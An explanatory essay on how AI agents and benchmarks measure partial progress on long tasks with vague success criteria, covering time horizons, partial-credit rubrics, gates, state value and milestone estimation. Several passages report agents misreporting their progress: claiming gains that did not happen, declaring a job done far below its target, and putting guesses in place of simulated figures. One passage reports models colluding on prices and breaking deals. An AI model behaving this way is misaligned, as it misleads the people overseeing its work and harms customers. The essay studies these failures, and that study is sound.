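# Judging partial progress on long tasks with unclear success criteria, and why AI models find it hard

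## What does it mean to be partway through a task?

Judging partial progress means estimating, before a task ends, how much of the work is done and how well it is likely to turn out. People do this often and mostly by feel, as when a builder looks over a half-finished house or a doctoral student reviews two years of notes. Language models now have to do it too, because developers give them tasks that run for hours or days with nobody watching each step. The model must judge whether it is on track, often without an exact statement of what a good result would be.

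### The basic terms

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It uses a tool, reads the result, and chooses what to do next, until either the model or the software around it ends the loop. This software, called the harness, gives the model its tools and memory and sets the rules for stopping. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that testing "an agent" means testing the model and the harness together.

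Suppose a woman asks an agent to organise a weekend reunion for forty relatives. The agent searches for houses, writes to owners and reads their replies. The harness passes its commands to a browser and a mailbox, and stops it once it has spent a set amount. A success criterion is a condition the finished work must meet to count as done. Here, it is a bed for every guest at a total cost under £6,000. A verifier is a procedure that decides whether the work meets a criterion. A short script could check the beds and the money by reading the confirmed bookings, and it should ignore the agent's closing message. Anthropic makes the same point about an agent that says it has booked a flight, where success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

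Other things the woman cares about take judgement. For those she could write a rubric, which is a list of criteria that are scored separately, usually weighted, and added up. Hers might include being easy to reach by train, having something for the children to do, and having food that suits the cousin with allergies. Along the way the agent makes intermediate products, such as a guest list and a shortlist of houses. It also reaches milestones, which are subgoals whose completion people take as evidence that the task has advanced, such as signing a rental contract.

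The remaining term, time horizon, describes how hard a task a model can manage. It is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the results:

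p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero, so p is one half.

Planning the reunion is a ten-hour task if a professional planner would need ten hours, even if the agent finishes in forty minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against reading this figure as the time an agent can work alone. METR also treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than one long task. A long-horizon task has many steps that depend on one another, as when someone debugs a complex system and each fix exposes a problem that only a person who knows the earlier work can understand.

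### Three meanings of progress

Someone who calls the reunion "half organised" may mean that the agent has used half the time or money, that it has met half the subgoals, or that a good weekend now looks much more likely than it did at the start.

Effort is the easiest of these to count and the least informative. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents work using a computer's command line, the average run across 17 models took 239 turns and 89 minutes, and cost nearly eleven dollars. Many of the runs hit the time limit with the work partly done, and these figures don't show how much of that work was useful.

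Counting completed subgoals is a better measure of progress. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate ordinary desktop software, has about 27 checkpoints per task, because a pass-or-fail grade would give the same mark to an agent that did nothing useful and one that missed only the last verification step. Turning checkpoints into a fair score is a separate problem. The count can also go down. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) notes that repeated checks can show progress continuing, stalling or disappearing. For example, an agent that moves the reunion to a cheaper weekend may lose the caterer it had already secured.

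The third meaning concerns prospects. The value of a state is the expected final result, given the work so far and whoever will continue it, so a half-written program is worth more to somebody who understands it than to somebody who will throw it away. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a study of agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, separates prospects from subgoals by having models report what they have achieved so far and forecast how the task will end. The forecast depends on actions the agent has yet to take, so inspecting the present state can't settle it. The models' early forecasts were too optimistic, and they lowered them as the work went on.

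Such a forecast is hard to check. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) states that progress has no objective ground truth on tasks where only the outcome is scored. Its experiments instead test indirectly whether a model's estimates are higher, step by step, in attempts that later succeed than in attempts that later fail.

The three meanings can conflict. For example, a team might have two months to find a coating that keeps a sensor dry. Exactly one of three candidates will work, and each takes a month to try. The team gives the first a 50% chance of being the one that works, the second 30% and the third 20%. With time for two attempts, it starts with an 80% chance of success. It spends a month on the first coating and completes nine of the ten steps in its plan, but the coating dissolves at the tenth.

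The project is half done if measured by effort. It had completed 90% of its subgoals the day before, but it now has nothing to deliver. Its chance of success is 60%, because 30 of the remaining 50 percentage points of probability are on the second coating.

The failed month can count as progress even though the team's chance of success fell from 80% to 60%. The 80% assumed two months of work, and one of those months was going to pass anyway. A newcomer who had the same single month left and didn't know about the failure would sensibly start with the first coating, the most promising one, and would certainly fail. Ruling out that coating raises the chance of success for whoever takes over from zero to 60%, provided that somebody recorded the result and the attempt was competent enough to rule anything out.

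Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, left a Claude model to write a cosmology program over a few days and had it keep a progress file (*Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, 2026). A typical entry in such a file records which method of solving the equations failed, why, and what replaced it. Mishra-Sharma warns that without those entries, the model will retry failed methods in later sessions.

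### Four ways a success criterion can be unclear

The sensor team knew what it was looking for, but often the criterion itself is unclear. It can be unclear in different ways, which call for different responses.

Sometimes nobody has stated what counts as success. *LHAW* (2026) creates such cases deliberately by taking tasks that agents can do with complete instructions and removing information that the outcome depends on. One of its examples is "Launch the campaign", which gives no measure of success. The omission can be tiny. Anthropic describes a task that asks for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests check only one location, so an agent can do everything asked and still fail. In cases like these, somebody knows the answer or could easily decide it, and the agent could find out by asking.

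A question helps less when competent judges disagree. Anthropic notes that experts may differ on whether a research report is comprehensive, and that a market survey has to meet a different standard from an investigation before a company purchase. Under the guide's rule, a good test task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and much ordinary professional work would not qualify. Kwa and colleagues had people grade solutions to a handful of METR's own software issues. Scores from outside contractors correlated at only 50–60%, while scores from the people who maintained the code correlated at 88–91%. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some apparent disputes about quality arise because the judges lack context.

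A criterion can also be exact and agreed on but useless during the task, because nobody can check it until later. If the reunion is meant to get two quarrelling branches of the family talking again, the organiser may not know until next Christmas whether it worked. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Until the result is known, the agent has to rely on indirect signs of progress, and it cannot yet check how good those signs are.

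Finally, people may discover the criterion only by doing the work, as with what planning theorists call wicked problems. In an experiment at Anthropic, an engineer had agents build whole applications from requests of one to four sentences. Before each stage, one agent proposed what it would build and how to check it, and a second agent reviewed the proposal until the two agreed on what "done" meant. For a video-game maker requested in a single sentence, the agreement covering the level editor had 27 criteria.

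The same engineer asked a model for a museum website and had it revise the site repeatedly. On the tenth round, the model dropped a polished, conventional page and built a three-dimensional gallery with doorways between the rooms. Nobody would have listed that as a requirement beforehand. Doing the work can also show that a written criterion was wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the booking policy that got the customer a better result.

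### What changes as a task grows from an hour to years

One task that Kwa and colleagues used is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. This takes a person 56 minutes. An agent can keep the whole task in view, and it can run the script, compare the output with the examples, and know within seconds how it is doing. A mistake wastes an hour at most.

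Memory becomes a problem when a task lasts for days, because a model can take in only so much text at once. Osmani notes in *Long-running Agents* that even a window of a million tokens (pieces of words) fills up, that performance drops well before it does, and that a new session starts blank. He repeats Anthropic's comparison to a project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. According to Mishra-Sharma, Claude models took roughly 2,000 sessions to write a working C compiler, a program that translates code for the machine.

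Notes and summaries carry information between sessions, but from the second session onwards, an agent's estimate of its progress can be no better than the notes it receives. The limit on memory can also distort an agent's decision to stop. Anthropic found that some models began to wrap up early when they thought they were near the end of their context window. This tendency was strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and largely absent in Opus 4.5.

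In longer tasks, more decisions also depend on earlier ones that nobody has checked. If each decision is right 99% of the time and no errors are corrected, 100 decisions in a row will all be right about 37% of the time, and 1,000 almost never. Real agents do notice and repair mistakes, so their odds are better than this, but the calculation shows why those repairs matter. In the cosmology program, a small error in the physics of the early universe shifts every later result. Mishra-Sharma recounts that the agent tested its code at a single setting of the parameters for a while. During that time, passing tests were weaker evidence of progress than they appeared.

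Feedback also becomes rarer as tasks get longer. A coding agent can run its tests every few minutes, whereas a project of several years may get real feedback only a handful of times, such as from a pilot study, a review or a launch. Even on short tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that all the models they tested often had trouble telling whether a solution was right when they lacked clear feedback or an easy way to check. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to guess a hidden function and penalized every probe. Those models are long out of date, but the task itself makes feedback scarce, so better models have to cope with that scarcity too.

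The goal also changes when a task takes a few years, because clients change their minds, prices and laws change, and the person who set the task may leave. A milestone that mattered a great deal in the first year can be irrelevant by the second, even if nobody made a mistake. This rarely happens in a task that takes an hour.

### The decisions that depend on the estimate

An agent needs to estimate its progress because it must repeatedly decide whether to continue, change its approach, ask for help, report, or stop.

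Choosing whether to continue or change course means comparing how each option is likely to turn out from this point on. The effort already spent matters only for what it taught or produced. In the website experiment, Anthropic's engineer built this choice into the loop. After every round of criticism, the model had to refine its current design if the scores were rising, or switch to a different one if they were not. Asking for help makes sense when the answer could improve the result enough to justify the interruption. An agent that has misjudged its progress will ask too late, or interrupt people with questions it could have answered itself.

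A progress report needs to cover both the subgoals met and the task's prospects, because the reader will make their own decisions. It also needs to be true, and it may not be. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes an agent that claimed an improvement in all 54 of its work cycles, although 56% of them brought none.

An agent should stop when its work meets the criterion, or when further gains no longer justify the effort. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) points out that many agent frameworks rely partly on the model's own signal to decide when a run ends. In one of the paper's runs, a simulated telecom support case, the agent declared the job complete with a connection speed of 27.5 megabits per second, when the target was at least 200. Mishra-Sharma describes a blunt remedy in which a loop sends the agent back each time it claims to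 have finished and asks whether it really has, up to a fixed number of rounds.

### How long the measured tasks are

Most of the measured evidence covers hours to days, and hardly any covers years. The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and by May 2026 METR was calling readings above 16 hours unreliable. Estimates are less precise near the top of the range. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. METR's update that month added tasks that should take people far longer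 than the original ones, according to Newsroom America.

The cosmology program offers evidence about longer tasks, since comparable efforts by specialists took months to years of researcher time. But it is a single project, and its progress was unusually easy to check because there was an established program to compare it against and a target of agreement to within 0.1%. The agent came within 1% on the main outputs, but did not reach acceptable accuracy in every regime. Mishra-Sharma dates this hands-off way of working to the year or so before March 2026, so no agent has had time to finish a project that takes several calendar years. Claims about how agents would judge their progress on such a project are extrapolations from shorter tasks and from human experience.

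## How can unfinished work be given a score?

Suppose a museum asks an AI agent to turn a diary written in cipher into readable text. The agent has to clean up the photographs of the pages, type out the symbols, work out the language and the kind of cipher, and then break the cipher. Each of these four stages needs the result of the one before. Suppose also that the museum knows from many similar jobs how often an agent gets through each stage and how long the stage takes.

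| Stage | Chance of success | Hours | Share of subtasks done afterwards | Share of time used afterwards | Chance of finishing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | | | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Clean the photographs | 0.9 | 5 | 25% | 4% | 5.6% |
| Type out the symbols | 0.8 | 10 | 50% | 12.5% | 7% |
| Identify language and cipher | 0.7 | 15 | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| Break the cipher | 0.1 | 90 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

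Before the agent starts, its chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1, or about 5%. After three stages, it has completed 75% of the subtasks in 25% of the expected time, and its chance of finishing is 10% because only the last factor remains. All three figures are correct, but people who build tests for agents disagree about which kind to use.

### Pass or fail

The simplest method gives 1 to work that meets the success criterion and 0 to everything else. The museum's agent scores 0 until somebody can read the diary. With this method, nobody has to decide how much a typed-out page is worth, and the average over many runs is easy to interpret because it is the share of jobs in which the client got what it asked for.

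But an agent that does thirty hours of sound work and then gets stuck on the cipher also scores 0. Successes are also rare. At a 5% success rate, a tester needs twenty runs on average to see one success, and a run can take up to 120 hours.

Pass rates can also make steady improvement look sudden. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that a slight fall in an agent's error rate can dramatically raise its success rate on a long task. On a twenty-step task where the agent can't fix its mistakes, raising its accuracy on each step from 90% to 95% triples its chance of finishing, from 12% to 36%.

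### Adding up the subtasks

A tester who wants to credit the parts can split the task into subtasks, give the work on subtask k a score r_k between 0 and 1, choose a weight w_k for each, and compute

R = (sum of w_k · r_k) / (sum of w_k)

With equal weights, R is 0.75 for the diary after three stages. If the museum weights the stages by their hours, R is 0.25. If it weights breaking the cipher at 7 and each of the other stages at 1, R is 0.3. The files are the same in all three cases, so a reader needs to know the weights to interpret R.

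*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* applies this formula to 46 tasks, which range from repairing a climate-data program to surviving as long as possible against a superhuman chess engine. A program grades the state of the agent's computer at the end of the run. Some subtasks are all-or-nothing, such as whether a service responds. Others have a score that falls as the error grows, or one that averages over many games. Subtasks have equal weight by default, but the designers gave the final goal more weight where they thought it necessary. In the repair tasks, the checks the agent can see carry little weight and most of the credit depends on harder, hidden cases, so an agent gains little by making its work look finished.

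The designers ran 17 models with a 90-minute limit and counted R of at least 0.95 as a pass. Of the 782 runs, 6.4% passed and 30.8% scored below 0.05. The other 62.8% earned partial credit, and pass-or-fail scoring would have grouped them with the runs that achieved almost nothing. The paper defines near misses as scores from 0.75 up to 0.95, and there were 90 of these compared with 50 passes. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, passed no task but had five near misses, the best scoring 0.94. Grok 4.20 also passed nothing. Counting only passes would rank the two models equally, although Kimi K2.6 had a mean score of 0.25 and Grok 4.20 had a mean of 0.10.

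Ranking the models by pass rate and by mean score gave similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean identical orders). According to the paper, near misses should give early warning of improvement, before passes appear. One pair of models from the same company fits this expectation, because the later model, Kimi K2.7 Code, passed three tasks. But a single pair is weak evidence, and the later model was a version specialised for coding.

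*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, from October 2026, has 77 tasks with a three-hour limit, and its grader also runs every 30 minutes while a model works. Among 15 models, GPT-6 Astra came first with a mean score of 0.69 and 37 passes, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.67 and 32. Across all models, 16.8% of 1,145 runs passed.

The choice of scoring method mattered most on 30 new tasks, in which the agent sees how a working scientific or engineering tool behaves in six cases and must write a program that behaves the same way in three hidden ones. Scores on these tasks averaged 0.221 when graded pass-or-fail and 0.653 when graded on six stages with partial credit. The paper rightly concludes that scoring only the outcome discards substantial progress, but the size of the gap also depends on how the designers divide a task into stages. In the museum example, four equal stages let an agent earn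 75% of the credit even though it will probably never read any of the diary.

The half-hourly grades are more reliable because they compare a run with itself on one fixed scale. Across 693 runs graded this way, the mean score rose from 0.29 after half an hour to 0.43 at the end. But 65 runs finished more than 0.05 below an earlier checkpoint, mostly in games and puzzles, where a bad move can ruin a good position. Agents achieved 42% of their passes after the first hour, and a one-hour limit would have ranked the model Hunyuan hy4 ninth instead of fourth.

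Counting an agent's actions is a poor substitute for grading its work. Overall, runs with more file-editing commands and fewer long streaks of repeated commands tended to score higher. But among the 800 runs that used the full three hours and still failed, such statistics did not reliably show which had made more progress.

### Trees of criteria

A flat list of criteria becomes awkward when a task has hundreds of parts. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, which takes an expert at least several days per paper. They arranged the criteria for each paper in a tree. The top item is a statement such as "the core contributions of the paper have been reproduced". The levels below split this into separate contributions and then finer outcomes, until an expert could check each bottom item in under 15 minutes. A bottom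 item scores 0 or 1, and every item above it gets the weighted average of the items directly beneath. The 20 trees have 8,316 bottom items in total, and each tree took several weeks to write with the help of one of the paper's original authors.

Arranging a rubric as a tree can keep a category with many items from outweighing one with few. The rubric for one of the papers has 921 bottom-level items: 872 on writing code, 28 on running it, and 21 on whether the results match the paper. If every item counted equally, an agent could score 95% with code that nobody had ever run. In a tree, the results can have their own branch, and whoever writes the rubric can give it as much weight as they choose.

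Starace and colleagues weighted items by importance, not difficulty. That suits a client who wants to know what has been delivered, but it makes the score a weak forecast of further progress, because an important part may also be easy. In the set-up that suited it best, OpenAI's o1 earned 43.3% of the credit for writing code, 4.5% for running it and 0.0% for matching results. Its overall score was about 24%, but this does not mean it had completed a quarter of a replication. The best of three human attempts, on a smaller set of papers, earned 72.4%, 20.4% and 8.9% in the same categories, so people also found matching results hardest.

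The model is long out of date, but the scale would have the same problem with a better one. The designers gave credit for code and for running it, rather than only for matching results, so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. They also made a cheaper version of the test that grades only the code, but o1's scores on it were a weak guide to its scores on the full test, with a correlation of just 0.48.

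### Requirements that come before any credit

Averages also have the weakness of letting good work in one place make up for a failure in another. Suppose the museum's agent types out every symbol correctly but saves its cleaned-up photographs over the only copies of the originals. An average could count this as three-quarters of a success, but no museum would.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, deal with such cases by checking requirements first. Their test draws on projects that professionals in 55 fields had already completed, and its most common scoring pattern is one they call gate-and-score. In one task, the agent writes the instructions for a machine that cuts a part out of a block. If the cutting tool would collide with something in the simulation, the score is 0. If it wouldn't, a program measures how far the simulated part's surface lies from a reference shape:

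score = 0.70 × (share of the surface within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share within 2 mm)

The gate stops an agent from collecting credit for a part that looks nearly right but that no workshop could make.

A gate can also be too strict. In a music task, the agent had to turn an orchestral recording into sheet music, a MIDI file (which stores the notes as data) and a screenshot. It exported the MIDI file, but the graders could not confirm the other two. The agent received a 0, and no one checked whether the notes were right. A musician might have been able to print the missing sheet music from the MIDI file in a few minutes. A zero makes sense when a fault makes the work unusable, but someone who sees only the zero can't tell whether the work is unusable or just needs a small repair.

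*CAP* (2026), a test of agents that work across several websites, gives the rule for a whole tree of criteria. Each item is either critical or non-critical, and the score s of the item above them is

- s = 0, if any critical item scores less than 1;
- s = the average of the non-critical items, if every critical item scores 1;
- s = 1, if every critical item scores 1 and there are no others.

The museum could make two items critical: that the original photographs survive and that the agent has invented no text. If the four stages are non-critical, work that has passed three of them scores 0.75 when both critical items are met and 0 otherwise. The museum has to use the critical label sparingly, because any critical item that scores below 1 reduces the total to 0. If it made the typed-out symbols critical and scored them by the share of correct pages, an agent with 199 of 200 pages right would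 get 0.

*sudo L7* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can do the work of senior engineers, is stricter still. An attempt passes only if it fully meets every criterion in the rubric's two most serious classes. A single confident claim that the work doesn't support can make an otherwise strong attempt fail. The paper defends this by comparing the attempt to a colleague's report, where one overstated claim makes a reviewer doubt the rest. The test also computes a score with partial credit, but its public ranking uses the pass rate.

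Negative marks are a middle option between averages and gates. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software specification design, scores each criterion 1 if the agent's work satisfies it, −1 if the work contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The weighted average can therefore fall below zero. An agent scores higher for leaving a question open than for answering it wrongly, and a client would often judge the work the same way.

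Reporting both a pass rate and a mean score is helpful, and Sun and colleagues do this. With OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-5.5 fully passed 38.1% of the tasks in one of the easier groups and had a mean score of 64.7%. On the hardest group, it passed none and had a mean score of 11.2%. With a simpler harness, the same model had a lower pass rate on that easier group (32.8%) but a higher mean score (67.4%). Someone who needs finished work would choose Codex, while someone who plans to have people complete the drafts might prefer the simpler harness.

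Gates catch only the faults their designers foresaw. In another of the tasks, an agent had to simulate how plastic fills a mould and report the pressures, forces and times. It scored 0.476, although it had estimated some of the figures instead of reading them from a completed simulation. An engineer about to pay for a steel mould might prefer an empty table to one with unmarked guesses in it. The partial score counts the correct entries but doesn't reflect the harm the others could do.

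The scoring rules of *K-Bench* (2026), a test built from real scientific requests, require the judge to score what the agent delivered, not what it promised. A plan for an analysis therefore doesn't count as an analysis, and a script that never ran doesn't count as results. Even then, a score is evidence only about the parts of the work that somebody checked. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that graders often check one part of a product, such as whether a figure is correct, and leave out the records behind it. If the museum checks ten pages of the diary, it needs a further reason, such as having picked those pages at random, to apply their score to the rest.

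### Following a balance

Some work, such as running a shop, has no list of subtasks and no natural end. The owner can still track a quantity that changes all the time, such as the money in the till.

*Vending-Bench* (2025) put an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job was simple, but agents often did worse as runs went on. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since released a harder version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the agent runs the business for a simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests. The score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

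A balance is easy to read and needs no weights, but it is a fair measure of progress midway through a task only if money earned early predicts money earned later. *CEO-Bench* (2026) contrasts the vending business with the larger simulated company that its agents run. In the vending business, Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average, and its balance grew steadily after some early ups and downs. In the larger company, the same model's best run started with $1 million, spent heavily at first on growth and the product, and later reached $12.6 million. Judging that run by its cash in the early months would have penalized the spending that later paid off.

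The diary has the opposite problem. The obvious measure of progress, the number of readable words, stays at zero for the first thirty hours and perhaps for most of the next ninety, so it wouldn't help the museum decide whether to go on.

Testers have tried to learn more from a balance by summarising it in several ways. *AhaBench* (2026) includes its own vending business and reports the final profit, the average profit over the 365 days, whether the business avoided bankruptcy, and the largest fall from an earlier peak. It also compares earnings in the first 90 days with earnings in the last 90. Only this comparison would show the difference between two agents that end the year with the same profit when one has stopped earning and the other is still improving.

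A cash balance also leaves out the stock the agent has bought. A tester can add the stock to the balance, but then has to decide what it is worth, and goods in the wrong place may be worth much less than they cost. In *AutoVend* (2026), for example, an agent supplies 20 machines from a shared warehouse, and the goods there can't meet any demand until the agent pays for a visit to put them on the shelves.

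A balance also doesn't show how the agent earned it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test, reported in August, in which three models ran competing machines and could email one another. They began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but an owner who cared about price-fixing would also want to know how it earned that money.

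### The value of a state

After three stages, the museum has to decide whether to pay for another ninety hours. For that decision it needs the value of the state. In symbols,

V(s, c) = expected final result, starting from state s, if c continues the work

If readable text counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the value is the chance of finishing. It starts at 5% and reaches only 10% after thirty hours of successful work. A museum that also has some use for the typed-out symbols could count them as 0.2 if the cipher stays unbroken. The value after three stages is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, compared with about 0.18 before the start. This calculation automatically accounts for a hard last stage, while R does so only if somebody has chosen the weights with that in mind.

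The value depends on c because someone still has to finish the work. The agent has a 10% chance of success from here. A specialist who has broken many ciphers of this kind might have a 60% chance with the same files. Another agent might distrust the typed-out symbols and start again from the photographs, so the earlier work would add nothing and its chance would be back at 5%. The value also depends on the budget. If the museum can pay for only forty more hours and the last stage needs ninety, the value is close to zero even though R is still 0.75.

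To find out what the work has added, the museum should compare each person's or agent's chance of success with and without it. Suppose the specialist would have had a 50% chance starting from the raw photographs. The agent's thirty hours of work have then raised the specialist's chance by ten percentage points and the agent's own by five.

Measured runs show the same dependence on who continues. On the 47 tasks of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* outside the 30 new reconstruction tasks, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both averaged 0.53 after one hour. After three hours, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.56 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.58. The difference is small, and each model continued from its own files, so differences between the files may explain part of it. A cleaner experiment would have each model finish the other's work.

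Starace and colleagues found a larger difference when they compared o1 with people who had, or were studying for, doctorates in machine learning. The model led in the early hours, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were reading the paper, but had overtaken the model after 24 hours. On three of the papers, the best human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. Time spent understanding the paper earned no points in the rubric, so a person who scored lower than the model early on could still have better prospects.

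A tester can estimate the value directly by copying the unfinished work, having the same agent complete it many times, and averaging the results. This takes a lot of agent time. For the diary, a hundred attempts at the last stage would take 9,000 hours, and the estimate of 10% would still have a standard error of three percentage points.

### Multiplying success rates

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to save some of that effort in 2024, for tasks on which agents rarely succeed. Højmark and colleagues describe and test their milestone method. A tester picks milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order and estimates the chance of reaching each one from the one before:

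P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance that an agent that has reached the first milestone will reach the second. To measure it, the tester starts the agent many times from the first milestone, using either a solution written by a person or files from an earlier successful run. The product of the remaining factors also estimates the value at any milestone for the agent being tested.

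Højmark and colleagues show mathematically that breaking a task up in this way reduces the random error if the milestones really are necessary. The size of the benefit depends on which stages are hard. A hundred full attempts at the diary would estimate the 5% chance with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. A hundred attempts at each stage would reduce that to about 1.6, but would include a hundred attempts at the ninety-hour stage, which only about fifty of the full attempts would reach. The gain is modest because nearly all the uncertainty is in the last stage.

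The method works much better when a task has two hard stages. If each stage has a 5% chance of success, a full attempt succeeds on average once in 400 tries, so a hundred full attempts would probably produce no successes. A hundred attempts at each stage would produce about five successes per stage, which is enough for a rough estimate of each stage's success rate.

The main objection concerns the fixed order. Højmark and colleagues chose ten tasks in which each step depended on the previous one, which should favour the method. They ran agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo a hundred times on each task and on each milestone. When they counted a full run as a success only if the agent submitted every milestone correctly and in order, the method's estimates were good for nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with a correct final answer, the method consistently underestimated the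 success rate, and for seven of the ten tasks the real rate fell outside its 97.5% confidence interval.

The estimates were too low because agents can reach a right answer while skipping a milestone or completing the milestones in another order. For example, an agent might skip the diary's third stage, identifying the type of cipher, by guessing that every entry opens with a date and using those dates to break the cipher. If skipping that stage made no difference to the last one, the real chance of success would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 7.2%, but the milestone method would still give 5%. The study covered only ten tasks and two old models, but this objection doesn't depend on the model. The problem may even be worse for stronger agents, if they find more of the alternative routes.

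Errors in the other direction are also possible. If the tester starts the last stage from a person's flawless copy of the symbols, the agent may do better than it would with its own copy, which passed the same milestone with a few mistakes. Passing the milestone doesn't measure how accurate the copy was, and the chance of breaking the cipher may depend on that accuracy.

Phuong and colleagues used a fallback method to estimate the chance of success on milestones that an agent never reaches. At each step the agent produces several suggestions, ranked by the probability the model assigns them, and an expert picks the first that would help. The further down the list the expert has to go, the lower the estimated chance of success. Picking suggestion number i multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is one half even for the top suggestion. An agent whose top suggestion was picked at each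 of twenty steps would therefore get an estimated chance of less than one in a million. On the same ten tasks, Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were far too low and had little correlation with the real success rates.

For the same reason, a list of milestones can mislead a supervisor during a single run. An agent working from the dates in the diary will have passed two milestones and appear stuck at the third. It may be closer to readable text than an agent that has identified the cipher but has no idea how to break it.

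## What are the first step and the intermediate products when the goal is vague?

The museum with the diary in cipher could list the project's four stages before the agent began because it knew what result it wanted. Many clients can't do this. They ask for a better product or an interesting finding, and the agent has to choose a first step before anyone has said what the work should achieve.

### Why a vague goal gives no direction

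Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) lists six features of a well-structured problem. The most important here is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver can also describe the start, the goal and every state in between in the same terms, and knows which moves lead from one state to another. It can express whatever it learns in those terms, predict accurately what its actions will do in the outside world, and do all this with a practical amount of computation. An ill-structured problem lacks some of these features. Simon saw no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

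The General Problem Solver, a program that Simon wrote with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw in the late 1950s, shows why the criterion matters so early. It used means-ends analysis, which finds a difference between the present state and the goal, then picks an action that reduces it. Before the program could start, somebody had to give it a description of the goal or a test for it, a way to detect differences, and a table linking each difference to the actions that reduce it.

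Suppose a car-parts company makes lidar sensors, which measure distances with reflected laser light, for £400 each. If the goal is to make the same sensor for £200, the difference is £200, and an agent can look for actions that cut costs. But if the company only asks the agent to figure out how to make car lidar less expensive, the agent has a direction but no specific goal. It can't tell whether a sensor with half the range at half the price is closer to what the company wants or further away, so means-ends analysis has no difference to reduce.

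Simon still thought that the ordinary methods of AI could handle such problems. In his example, an architect starts with a family's needs and a budget, and most of the requirements come up during the work. When designing the heating, the architect thinks of a target temperature and the coldest weather to expect, and for a while has a well-structured problem, though the house as a whole remains ill structured. But a later decision can undo an earlier one without the architect noticing. The finished design may then pass every test the architect thinks of at the end and still break a requirement that it met months before.

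Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, were much more pessimistic about social policy. They called its problems wicked, because nobody can describe them definitively and people disagree about what the public good is. A wicked problem also has no rule for when to stop, unlike a chess puzzle, which ends at checkmate, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience.

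Simon explains how an agent can begin without a full specification, and Rittel and Webber explain why somebody may have to decide in advance when the agent should stop. Both ideas are needed for the lidar task, since the company can simply decide what price is low enough, but people may keep disagreeing about how safe a car with a weaker sensor has to be.

### Three first steps toward cheaper lidar

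An agent could reasonably begin the lidar task in at least three ways.

| First step | What it assumes about the goal | What a judge could check on day one | What the judge couldn't check yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the known lidar designs with the price of their parts | Parts are the main cost, and a good enough design already exists | Whether a well-known design is missing and the prices match suppliers' quotes | Whether the company could build any of them for less |
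| Break down the cost of the company's own sensor | The company wants to keep this sensor and its performance | Whether the items add up to £400 | Whether a cheaper part would work |
| Calculate how far the car needs to see | The company would sell a weaker sensor | The arithmetic and the braking figures | Whether carmakers would buy it |

The last row needs only a short calculation of stopping distance. A car at 30 metres per second that takes half a second to react and then slows by 6 metres per second each second needs 15 + 30²/(2 × 6) = 90 metres to stop. If the current sensor sees 250 metres, the company seems to be paying for range it doesn't need. On a wet road, the car might slow only half as fast and need 165 metres, which removes much of the apparent surplus. A judge can check this calculation on the first day, but it won't settle whether the company wants to sell a weaker sensor.

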